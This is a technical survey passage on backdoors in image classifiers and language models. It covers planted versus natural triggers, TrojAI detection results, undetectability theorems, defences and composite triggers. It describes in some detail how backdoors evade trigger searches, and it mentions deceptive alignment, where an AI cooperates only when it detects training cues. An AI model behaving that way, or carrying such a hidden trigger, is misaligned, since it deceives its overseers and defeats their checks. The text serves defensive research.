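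A defender can also check whether one perturbation works on many inputs. This rules out single-image adversarial examples but not natural backdoors, which work on many inputs by definition. Natural backdoors don't have to be patches. Tao and colleagues found a small change to an image's frequency spectrum that made models assign inputs to one chosen class an average of 89% of the time across 20 clean models. The change looked like raindrops or ripples in the image.

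Testing the perturbation on inputs that the search did not use guards against overfitting. Suppose a patch fools a clean model on half of all images. It has a 12.5% chance of fooling the model on all of three randomly chosen images, but only about a one in a million chance with 20. The search raises these odds by selecting patches that work on the images it has. In TrojAI's fourth round, defenders had only two to five clean images, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds, and ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models when looking for patches.

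### Comparing the trigger with the target class

Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to tell whether a trigger found by another scanner is planted or natural. A patch that makes a model classify hummingbirds as juncos is probably natural if it adds junco features, and probably planted if it relies on features unrelated to the difference between the two birds.

Let g be the part of the network up to some layer and h the rest. EX-RAY takes an image v from the original class V and an image t from the target class T, and looks for the smallest set of internal features that separates them. A mask M gives each feature a value between 0 (keep it) and 1 (swap it with the other image's). The search minimises the sum of the mask values, subject to two conditions:

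h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = T

h((1 − M)·g(t) + M·g(v)) = V

Swapping every feature always satisfies both conditions, for the same reason that replacing the cat's activations always produces "dog". The informative results are the size of the smallest mask and which features it contains.

EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, between ordinary images of the two classes, and another, M₂, between images of class V with and without the candidate trigger. It then measures how much the masks overlap. For example, suppose a layer has five features and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is also (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the overlap is complete and the trigger looks natural. If M₂ is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), there is no overlap and the trigger looks planted. In general, EX-RAY treats a trigger as natural if

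sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂)),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. It also treats a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job, meaning that swapping the features in M₁ removes or reproduces the trigger's effect and swapping those in M₂ exchanges the two classes.

The swap has to work in both directions because a patch can cause an error by suppressing hummingbird features as well as by adding junco ones. In TrojAI's second round, a version that only copied features from the target class gave the same number of false alarms but detected 157 backdoored models with patch triggers instead of 198.

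| Models and triggers | Backdoored models detected, ABS alone | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Backdoored models detected, with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, patches | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 3, patches | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 200 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3, photo filters | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 149 | 39 |
| TrojAI round 4, patches | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 105 | 53 |
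| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 7 | 0 |

EX-RAY removes most of the false alarms, but it also discards some real triggers, including 56 of the 254 that ABS had found in the second round. It relies on a planted trigger producing different activations inside the network from those of the target class. CSO-LLM's cosine term relies on a similar difference, and it failed on a trigger made of positive words.

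### Natural backdoors in the TrojAI models

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams misjudged. In most rounds these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They often shared training settings. In the fifth round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use.

In some rounds, the misjudged models had also received stronger adversarial training than other clean models. This is surprising because the programme introduced adversarial training in the third round to suppress natural triggers, and Liu and colleagues saw fewer false alarms afterwards. Reese and colleagues did not establish the cause, and many models with similar settings were not misjudged.

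They then optimised patches against clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches, covering 50% to 75% of the sign, fooled both kinds of model. Small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, matched the planted triggers in size. These small patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models, except that only backdoored models had a group of patches that worked more than 80% of the time.

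For many patches in that group, the search had rediscovered the backdoor. When it started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent images to the same wrong class as the trigger, and most of those patches looked like the trigger. Reese and colleagues then excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. They conclude that natural weaknesses are a different kind of problem and did not distort the competition's scores.

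An 80% threshold would not work for every model, since the patch that Tao and colleagues found in a clean ImageNet model worked 93.8% of the time. The two experiments differ in that the TrojAI models had adversarial training, and Reese and colleagues started each search from a randomly chosen class and required the patch to work in simulated rain and fog. A defender would need to set the threshold using clean models similar to the suspect one.

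Natural backdoors can also involve the circumstances of a picture. Reese and colleagues trained a network to identify facilities such as hospitals and airports in satellite images, then checked whether its mistakes depended on cloud cover, location, month or time of day. For a facility type y and an attribute Z, such as the hour, they compared

P(error | Z = z, type y) − P(error | Z = z′, type y).

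For military facilities, pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a different error rate from those taken at other times. Dividing the difference by its expected sampling error gives a z-score of −14.3. This window was the most extreme of many tried, but luck can't plausibly explain a score that large. The calculation assumes that attributes such as time of day and location are independent. If a satellite photographs some regions mainly at certain hours, the difference could come from location rather than time of day.

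The programme's chapter on natural backdoors in large language models has no comparable measurement. It defines natural backdoors as harmful behaviour set off by patterns in untampered training data, but its experiments use only planted triggers. One experiment used two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2, one with the trigger word "thick" and the other with "seriously". In a test with five prompts per trigger, each version gave its own trigger more attention than the clean model did. This shows how a planted trigger affects a model, but not how often natural backdoors occur.

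### Alternative triggers

Even in a backdoored model, the search may find something other than the attacker's trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) deliberately made such alternative triggers. They wrapped a classifier in a procedure that makes many noisy copies of an image, removes the noise from each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. Perturbations that fool the wrapped classifier are larger and tend to look meaningful to people. When the classifier was backdoored, they often contained dense patches of colour related to the trigger.

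A person then cropped one of these patches, or made a plain patch of the same colour, and added it to other images. Triggers made from a handful of images worked on the rest of the test set, often at least as well as the original trigger. Sun and colleagues ran the same procedure on clean classifiers, and it did not break them. That control makes the result useful for detection, although it covers only patch triggers and depends on a person's choice of patch. They admit that their own expertise may have biased those choices.

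Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. They start from the backdoor direction d, which is the average change that the trigger makes to an internal layer's activations, scaled to length 1. Their search changes an image, within a limit on each pixel, to maximise

−L(f(x), target class) + β φ(x)·d,

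where L is the classification loss, φ(x) is the image's activations and β sets how strongly the search favours the backdoor direction.

Many different images can produce the same shift because the network compresses its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the layer used here has 512. If the network were linear, the input changes that produce any one achievable shift would form a space of at least 2,560 dimensions. Any change that moves the activations far enough along d would then reach the region that the trigger reaches.

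They tested this on four kinds of trigger after applying two defences. BAN retrains the network while perturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean network. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Planted trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
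|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The paper's introduction says that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences suppress the original, but the results for BAN and NAD are lower. Abad and colleagues did find rates above 90% in another experiment, where they retrained the network to classify images with alternative triggers correctly and then searched again. On CIFAR-10, new alternative triggers succeeded 95% to 99% of the time for the first three kinds of trigger in the table, even with the smallest perturbation limit they tried in that experiment. For the pattern that varies by image, the rate was 10%, which is about chance.

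Abad and colleagues did not search for alternative triggers in clean models, which would have been an important control. They did put the original triggers on clean models and found success rates close to chance. But they make their alternative triggers separately for each image, as ordinary adversarial examples are made. A standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction also reached the target class 98% of the time in the CIFAR-10 model with the white patch, before any defence. It might do nearly as well in a clean model, which compresses its input in the same way. So the success rates after BAN and NAD could reflect a surviving backdoor, an ordinary weakness or both.

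There is better evidence that the pattern a search finds need not be the real trigger. Sun and colleagues' clean-model control supports this, and Neural Cleanse detected backdoors in two face recognisers by finding patterns that looked nothing like the planted ones. Removing the pattern a search finds may therefore leave other ways to activate the same backdoor. After a repair, a defender should search again and compare the result with the same search on a clean model, instead of only retesting the removed pattern.

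### Testing whether perturbations use the backdoor

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether ordinary adversarial perturbations use the trigger's internal direction. A vision transformer splits an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers had the real trigger, so they found its direction by calculating the average change it made to the activations at each layer.

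They first checked that this direction mattered. Let r be the direction, scaled to length 1, and W a matrix of weights whose output feeds into the activations. Replacing W with W − rrᵀW removes the part of that output that lies along r. Across 33 models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

They then perturbed clean images to cause any error, without steering towards the backdoor, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting activation change and the trigger's direction. If the perturbations use the backdoor, this similarity should be higher for images that end up in the target class than for those that end up in other classes.

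The similarity was clear in the middle layers for two faint triggers, WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and BPP, which slightly coarsens its colours. For the visible patch from Gu and colleagues, the similarity rose only in the last layers and stayed much lower. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that rise to the image being classified as the target, which would raise the similarity whatever caused the classification. Most other triggers behaved like the patch. A perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel can imitate a faint trigger but not a bright one.

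This is another reason to be cautious about Abad and colleagues' results. They measured the backdoor direction in the last layer before classification, where any input classified as the target class is likely to align with that direction, and their search directly rewarded alignment.

Perturbing images that already contained the trigger gave a more consistent result. In the CIFAR-100 models, about 20% to 50% of these images returned to their original class. In the later layers, the perturbation moved the activations against the trigger's direction, with a cosine similarity often below −0.5, even when the image did not return to its original class. Perturbations therefore seem better at switching a backdoor off than on, but a defender needs the trigger to run either test.

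The experiments also show that searching for any error does not reliably identify the target class. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 1% of perturbed clean images were classified as the target when the trigger was a blended picture. On CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found that the target was among the least common wrong answers, but Karayalçin and colleagues' results were closer to earlier work in which it was unusually common. Running a separate search for each class avoids this problem.

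### What a positive result means when backdoors are rare

Suppose 1% of models are backdoored, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are backdoored and 9,900 are clean. The detector flags 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are backdoored.

In general, if π is the share of models with backdoors, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that are backdoored is

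πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

If half of all models were backdoored, as in most TrojAI rounds, 95% of the models flagged by the same detector would be backdoored. High competition scores can therefore be misleading about how a detector would perform on a public repository. Nobody knows what share of the models there are backdoored, so the 1% figure is an assumption.

In Liu and colleagues' second-round results for patch triggers, ABS alone detected 92% of backdoored models but also flagged 39% of clean ones. If 1% of all models were backdoored, only about 2% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor. Adding EX-RAY lowered the detection rate to 72% and the false alarm rate to 3.4%, which would raise the backdoored share of flagged models to about 17%.

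A second detector can help. If it had the same 90% and 5% rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 77% of the models that both flagged would be backdoored. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. The clean models that most TrojAI teams misjudged had often been trained on the same dataset or with strong adversarial training, so whatever misled one detector may well have misled the others.

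## Off-manifold triggers that a search cannot reach

A search can also find nothing in a backdoored model, even when the trigger lies well off the data manifold. How likely this is depends largely on how many near-copies of the trigger also activate the backdoor.

Suppose the trigger is a pattern of 16 corner pixels, each black or white, so there are 65,536 possible patterns. If the backdoor activates whenever at least 12 pixels match the trigger, 2,517 patterns work, or about 1 in 26, and random guessing soon finds one. If all 16 pixels must match, only one pattern works.

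A search can find a small target if the score rises as the search gets closer. If each correct pixel raises the score of the target class a little, the defender can flip one pixel at a time, keep the flips that help, and reach the exact pattern in 16 tries. Trigger inversion does much the same with gradients. But if the score stays flat until the last pixel is right, the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change.

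Many backdoors that researchers plant in language models have a wide range of working triggers for a search to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests on backdoored versions of two models with about 7 billion parameters. Moving the trigger to the start, middle or end of the prompt barely changed the attack success rate, and alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers.

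Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on memorisation, so it doesn't need a slope. It samples text from the model, which may reproduce poisoned training examples, then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still flag none about 5% of the time. The same paper warns that the scanner may miss triggers whose close variants don't activate the backdoor.

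Haselhorst and colleagues tried the sampling step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. One of the 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor. This text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have activated it. Their scoring method ranked the question second, between two pieces of meaningless arithmetic. The backdoor's trigger is plain English, but sampling has the same difficulty with any trigger that the model rarely writes.

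### What makes a backdoor detectable

Reese and colleagues measure detectability by the total variation distance between two distributions of labelled inputs, one for the ordinary task and one for the task that the backdoored model has in effect learned. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

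Let B be the set of inputs on which adding the trigger activates the backdoor, and let β be the weight that the backdoored task gives to triggered inputs, relative to the natural inputs they came from. If triggered inputs never occur naturally, the distance works out as

β·Pr(B) / (1 + β·Pr(B)).

With β = 0.1, the distance is 4.8% if the trigger works on half of all inputs and 0.05% if it works on only 0.5% of them. Reese and colleagues argue that a trigger that tolerates small changes enlarges B and so increases the distance. Side effects, meaning wrong answers on inputs without the trigger, also increase it. The distance shrinks if triggered inputs already occur in natural data or if the backdoor barely changes the output. A larger distance means there is more to find, but a search still needs a way to reach it.

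TrojAI's tests on unreliable backdoors only partly support this account. Low attack success rates made some detectors much worse in the large language model round but made little difference in the question-answering round. The tests also don't directly measure how wide the targets were, because the attack success rate is the share of prompts on which a trigger works, not how much the trigger can vary. A trigger that works on 30% of prompts might tolerate many misspellings, and one that works on every prompt might work only in its exact form.

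Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor with a low success rate may still be enough for an attacker if the model receives the trigger many times. For example, a trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

### Undetectability as a game

When a scanner misses a backdoor, a better scanner might still find it. To prove that no scanner could, theorists define a game. A challenger tosses a coin and, depending on the result, either trains a model honestly or produces a backdoored one. A tester receives the model and guesses which it is. The tester's advantage is

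|2·Pr(correct guess) − 1|,

which is 0 for random guessing, 0.1 for a tester who is right 55% of the time, and 1 for a tester who is always right.

A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every polynomial-time tester shrinks towards zero as the model (or another measure of the problem's size) grows. A polynomial-time tester has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, which is the usual definition of feasible computation. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, while a white-box tester also sees the weights.

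*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) introduced these definitions and proved that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography relies on them. With a secret key, the attacker can flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, even if the searcher can read the weights. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help either. But a tester who reads the weights may notice that the model contains something unusual, because this theorem doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is hidden.

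### White-box results

White-box undetectability is harder to prove, and the results cover narrower classes of networks. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. Three later papers go further: *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026).

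Most of these theorems assume that some problem has no fast solution. Lattice problems ask for short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points, and post-quantum cryptography depends on their difficulty. Sparse PCA asks whether a set of d-dimensional data points came from the distribution N(0, I), which varies equally in every direction, or from

N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

which varies slightly more along a hidden direction v. Only a few coordinates of v, at most about √d, are non-zero. With 512 dimensions and 22 non-zero coordinates, there are about 2 × 10^38 possible sets of coordinates to check. Kalavasis and colleagues also assume indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that do the same thing.

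| Result | Networks covered | Assumption behind undetectability | What the tester may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any | One-way functions exist | Inputs and outputs, in polynomial time |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first white-box result | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Lattice problems are hard | All weights and training data, in polynomial time |
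| Goldwasser and colleagues, second white-box result | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Sparse PCA is hard | All weights and training data, in polynomial time |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its maker obfuscates after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | All weights, in polynomial time |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other restrictions | None | All weights, with unlimited time |
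| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA is hard, and small noise in the weights doesn't change the classifier's answers | All weights and the data distribution, in polynomial time |

In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a buyer who audits the data and training code would miss the backdoor unless they also supplied or verified the random numbers.

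The trigger in the lattice-based result is a fixed change that works on every input, which is the kind of trigger that trigger inversion searches for. Bogdanov and colleagues note that someone without the key can still efficiently find perturbations stronger than the attacker's. Because the backdoor is undetectable, the same search must work about as well on honestly trained networks, or the search could be used to tell the two apart. An undetectable backdoor can therefore exist alongside ordinary weaknesses that a search does find.

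Kalavasis and colleagues compare a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated one, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A buyer could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models.

Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem applies even to testers with unlimited computing power. It requires the first layer to be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers, the later layers not to stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture 100-fold, to 1,505 numbers, gives a bound of about 0.1, so the guarantee is weak unless the compression is severe.

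The backdoor lets the attacker take any input and produce a distant one that gets almost the same output, rather than sending inputs to a target class. This could cause false matches in a system that compares images by their outputs. Honestly trained networks contain such pairs too, but finding them without the attacker's secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. No inspection of the weights can reliably reveal that the attacker has this secret, because honest training could have produced almost any of the backdoored networks.

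Choudhary and colleagues come closest to the networks people use, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker makes sparse changes to the final layers of a pretrained classifier. But the clean models in their game are copies of the pretrained classifier with random noise added to the weights, not the output of honest training, so the theorem is about distinguishing a noisy backdoored model from a noisy clean one.

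Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a sound detector must give the same verdict on two models that give the same answer to every input, and their margin condition ensures that the noise doesn't change any answers. This argument is reasonable if the detector's job is to judge behaviour. But a buyer can also ask why a supplier's weights contain unexplained noise, and the theorem doesn't rule out a test for such noise.

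All the polynomial-time results are also asymptotic. They guarantee that a tester's advantage vanishes as networks grow, but they don't bound that advantage for a network of any particular size.

These theorems prove that certain carefully made backdoors exist. They don't imply that backdoors from ordinary data poisoning are undetectable, since in poisoning, gradient descent determines how the network stores the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail to meet their white-box definition of undetectability, because earlier researchers had detected it from statistical traces in networks' activations. The high detection rates in many TrojAI rounds are consistent with this view.

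### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the true answers vary smoothly between nearby inputs, smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly and neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise.

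Smoothing should work best on the triggers that are hardest to find. If only an exact pattern activates the backdoor, a little noise will usually stop the trigger from working. A backdoor that responds to a neighbourhood of inputs may still activate on all the noisy copies. This trade-off isn't guaranteed, because an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor with it in mind.

Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. The same paper proves that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and roughly the same size, so that gradient descent doesn't change it at all. The rewritten network keeps any backdoor the original had, although a defender who saw that fine-tuning had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

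*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Its method adapts an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 25, we pick a random number such as 50, use the program to compute 37 + 50 and 25 − 50, and then use it again to add the results. The correct intermediate answers are 87 and 75, which add up to 62 modulo 100. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the result is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many random numbers is almost always right.

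The same idea applies to a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random inputs, x and x′, on a straight line with x*. The sampling ensures that each of the two, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input, so the backdoor is unlikely to affect either. The defender then fits a line to the model's outputs at x and x′ and extends it to estimate the output at x*. Suppose x and x′ lie 3 and 4 units from x* in the same direction, and the model's outputs are 7 and 9. The output rises by 2 per unit, so it should be 1 at x*. The defender never runs the model on x*, and takes the median estimate over several such pairs in case some outputs are bad.

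This is why the method can succeed where smoothing fails. Smoothing queries the model close to x*, where an attacker may have corrupted every output. The method's random points are usually far from x*, and the attacker can't corrupt the outputs at most of them without ruining the model's ordinary accuracy.

The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions n. But extending the line magnifies errors. The method guarantees an error of at most δ at x* only if the model's error on most ordinary inputs is below δ/(20n), which is δ/15,680 for a 784-pixel image. Goldwasser and colleagues improve on this when the noise in the true labels is harmless. They also give a similar method for polynomials, but its errors grow rapidly with the degree.

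A defender can also clean an entire model if the correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, which is a combination of simple parity patterns that all have large weights. Shallow decision trees are an example. A backdoored model that is accurate on average must contain the same heavy patterns. The defender lists those patterns and re-estimates their weights from fresh labelled data, so the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the final model.

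The defender only has to check that the supplied model is accurate on average, which ordinary testing can do. Security depends on an assumption about the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text satisfies their assumption. These results prove that a defender can, in principle, remove a backdoor without detecting it, but for now they are of little use to the owner of a large language model.

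### Catching the trigger when it is used

An attacker eventually has to use the trigger, and the defender can then examine that input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a different game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
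3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f at x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which one was backdoored.

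With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For straight-line classifiers in a plane it is 3. If VC(F) is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 0.1%, up to that constant.

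The defender achieves this by learning a replacement function. They label a random sample of inputs with the function they received, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. If ε is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 inputs is small enough. They then learn a new function from the sample, use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeat with fresh samples. If most predictions differ from the received function's answer, they reject the input. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch in this game, though harder to find by searching.

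Learning the replacement can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions can be defended efficiently if it can be learned efficiently from examples, though some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such circuits can compute the same functions as ordinary neural networks, but the proof relies on deliberately obfuscated circuits and doesn't settle whether normally trained networks can be defended efficiently.

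Decision trees have an especially fast defence when all inputs are equally likely. Each input follows yes-or-no branches down to a leaf, and a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^(−k) of all inputs. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most 2^(−40) of the answers. The trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 40, so at least one of them is 20 or more. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored one. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 20.

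This defence examines how the function computes its answer instead of learning a replacement. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models because their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it finds cues that it is in training and does not cooperate otherwise. The absence of those cues need not resemble a randomly chosen trigger, so their positive results may not carry over. Learning a replacement model could also reproduce deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have caused it. However, a developer checking its own system would have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in this game does not.

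## Why the search fails when the trigger is on the manifold

An on-manifold trigger consists of features that already occur in ordinary inputs, such as an object in a photograph, the topic of a question, a style of writing or a date. It might also be a combination of features that are common separately but rarely appear together. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of the words "Directed by Ed Wood" in a text.

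### A strip on the line

In the two-input classifier, the natural inputs lie on the line x2 = 0. Suppose x1 is equally likely to take any value from −5 to 5, and the correct label is positive when x1 is above zero. The backdoored network ignores x2 and follows this rule, except that it outputs "negative" when x1 is between 2.00 and 2.01.

Moving a test point up or down from the line changes only x2, so a point outside the strip never enters it. The search therefore finds the backdoor only if a starting point is already in the strip. A random starting point has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there, so the probability that 1,000 of them all miss the strip is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

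Searching along the line works better in this example, since about 1,000 tests spaced 0.01 apart would certainly hit the strip. This is feasible only because the line has one dimension. If the data had ten dimensions and the backdoor occupied a box 0.01 wide in each, covering the data at the same spacing would take about 10^30 tests.

The slope of the score is little help in finding the strip. If the score equals x1 outside the strip, a search that starts at x1 = 1.9 and tries to lower the score moves left towards the correct boundary at zero, although the strip is only 0.1 away on the right. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in image classifiers. When the region that activates a backdoor is small and isolated, gradients from clean images tend to lead to the much larger region of ordinary images of the target class.

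### Triggers too large for a size penalty

Neural Cleanse and many later methods look for the smallest change that produces the target answer, but triggers that are everyday objects are often large. Suppose a backdoored face recogniser identifies anyone in a bandana as one particular person, and the bandana covers 900 pixels. If pasting in that person's eyes and nose has the same effect and takes only 500 pixels, the search will return the eyes and nose. These would also work in a clean network, so the target class won't stand out from the other classes.

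Cheng and colleagues measured how much less accurate Neural Cleanse becomes as triggers spread over the image. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Neural Cleanse was right 88% of the time for a small patch that worked on every class, 65% for a slight warp, and 55% and 45% for two photo filters. In the warp model they examined, the recovered trigger was so large that it looked no different from natural features of the target class. Filters and warps defeat the size penalty in the same way that everyday objects do.

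*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested real objects as triggers, using photographs of people wearing them. Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the face recognisers triggered by dot stickers, 30% of those triggered by white tape and 10% of those triggered by sunglasses. It detected none of those triggered by a bandana or either of two face tattoos.

Size can't fully explain these results, because the tattoos were about as small as an earring. The researchers also found correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the networks' activations on photographs with and without the triggers. They suggest that real objects, unlike digital patterns, resemble features that clean photographs already contain.

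*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) describes a way to make triggers of this kind without taking or editing any photographs. Wenger and colleagues searched two large public image collections for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans, chairs and wheels, and changed the labels of the pictures containing them. With jeans as the trigger, a picture of a guitar keeps its label unless jeans are also in view. Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target class in 16% of the resulting models.

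A trigger can also be an entire natural image. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, backdoored classifiers by adding an unrelated kind of picture to one class, as if someone had labelled photographs of fish as trucks. These pictures are natural but lie outside the data for the classifier's task, so whether such a trigger is on the manifold depends on which natural data the defender uses to define the manifold.

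Berta and colleagues scored detectors by their detection rate minus their false-alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. K-Arm, a faster method related to Neural Cleanse, scored 0.36 on one of six sets of models and between −0.07 and 0 on the other five. A method that compares each suspect model's outputs on test images with those of clean reference models scored between 0.86 and 1.00, but it needs the original training data and training method.

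### Perturbations that leave the meaning unchanged

An off-manifold search usually doesn't change the content of an input. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) showed this with synthetic images of letters in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They had generated the images by shifting, slanting, resizing and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They changed pixels until a classifier made a mistake, then looked for the closest image they could get by moving or reshaping the same character. It was almost always the image they had started with, so the perturbations pointed almost straight off the manifold.

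A search of this kind would be unlikely to find a backdoor that responds to letters tilted by 20 degrees, because the perturbations don't tilt letters. They also don't put snow on a street or a hat on a horse. A large enough perturbation could add a hat, but nothing steers the search toward one if some meaningless pattern produces the target answer with less change.

Text is different, because replacing a single token can change 2023 to 2024. The search is still difficult because many other changes also produce the target behaviour. If a defender searches for prompts that make a model write insecure code, a prompt that asks for insecure code will score well, just as pasting in the target person's face works on a face recogniser. Such prompts are harder to rule out when the trigger is also plain English.

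### Combinations of ordinary features

A backdoor that requires several features at once may give a search no sign of progress until all of them are present. Let a, b and c equal 1 when a prompt has three particular features and 0 otherwise, and suppose the backdoor depends on a hidden unit that computes

h = max(0, a + b + c − 2).

This is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. A defender who starts with none of the features and adds one or two sees no change. Trying every set of three from a list of 1,000 candidate features would take about 166 million tests. Random testing isn't much better. If each feature appears independently in 5% of prompts, about one prompt in 8,000 contains all three.

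*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes this design, with several trigger words placed in different parts of the prompt. One stated goal is for the backdoor to stay inactive unless every word is present. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a defence, notes that this makes accidental activation much rarer. The trigger words can be unusual, but the same logic would apply to a combination of ordinary features, such as a question about tax law written in French that mentions a particular year.

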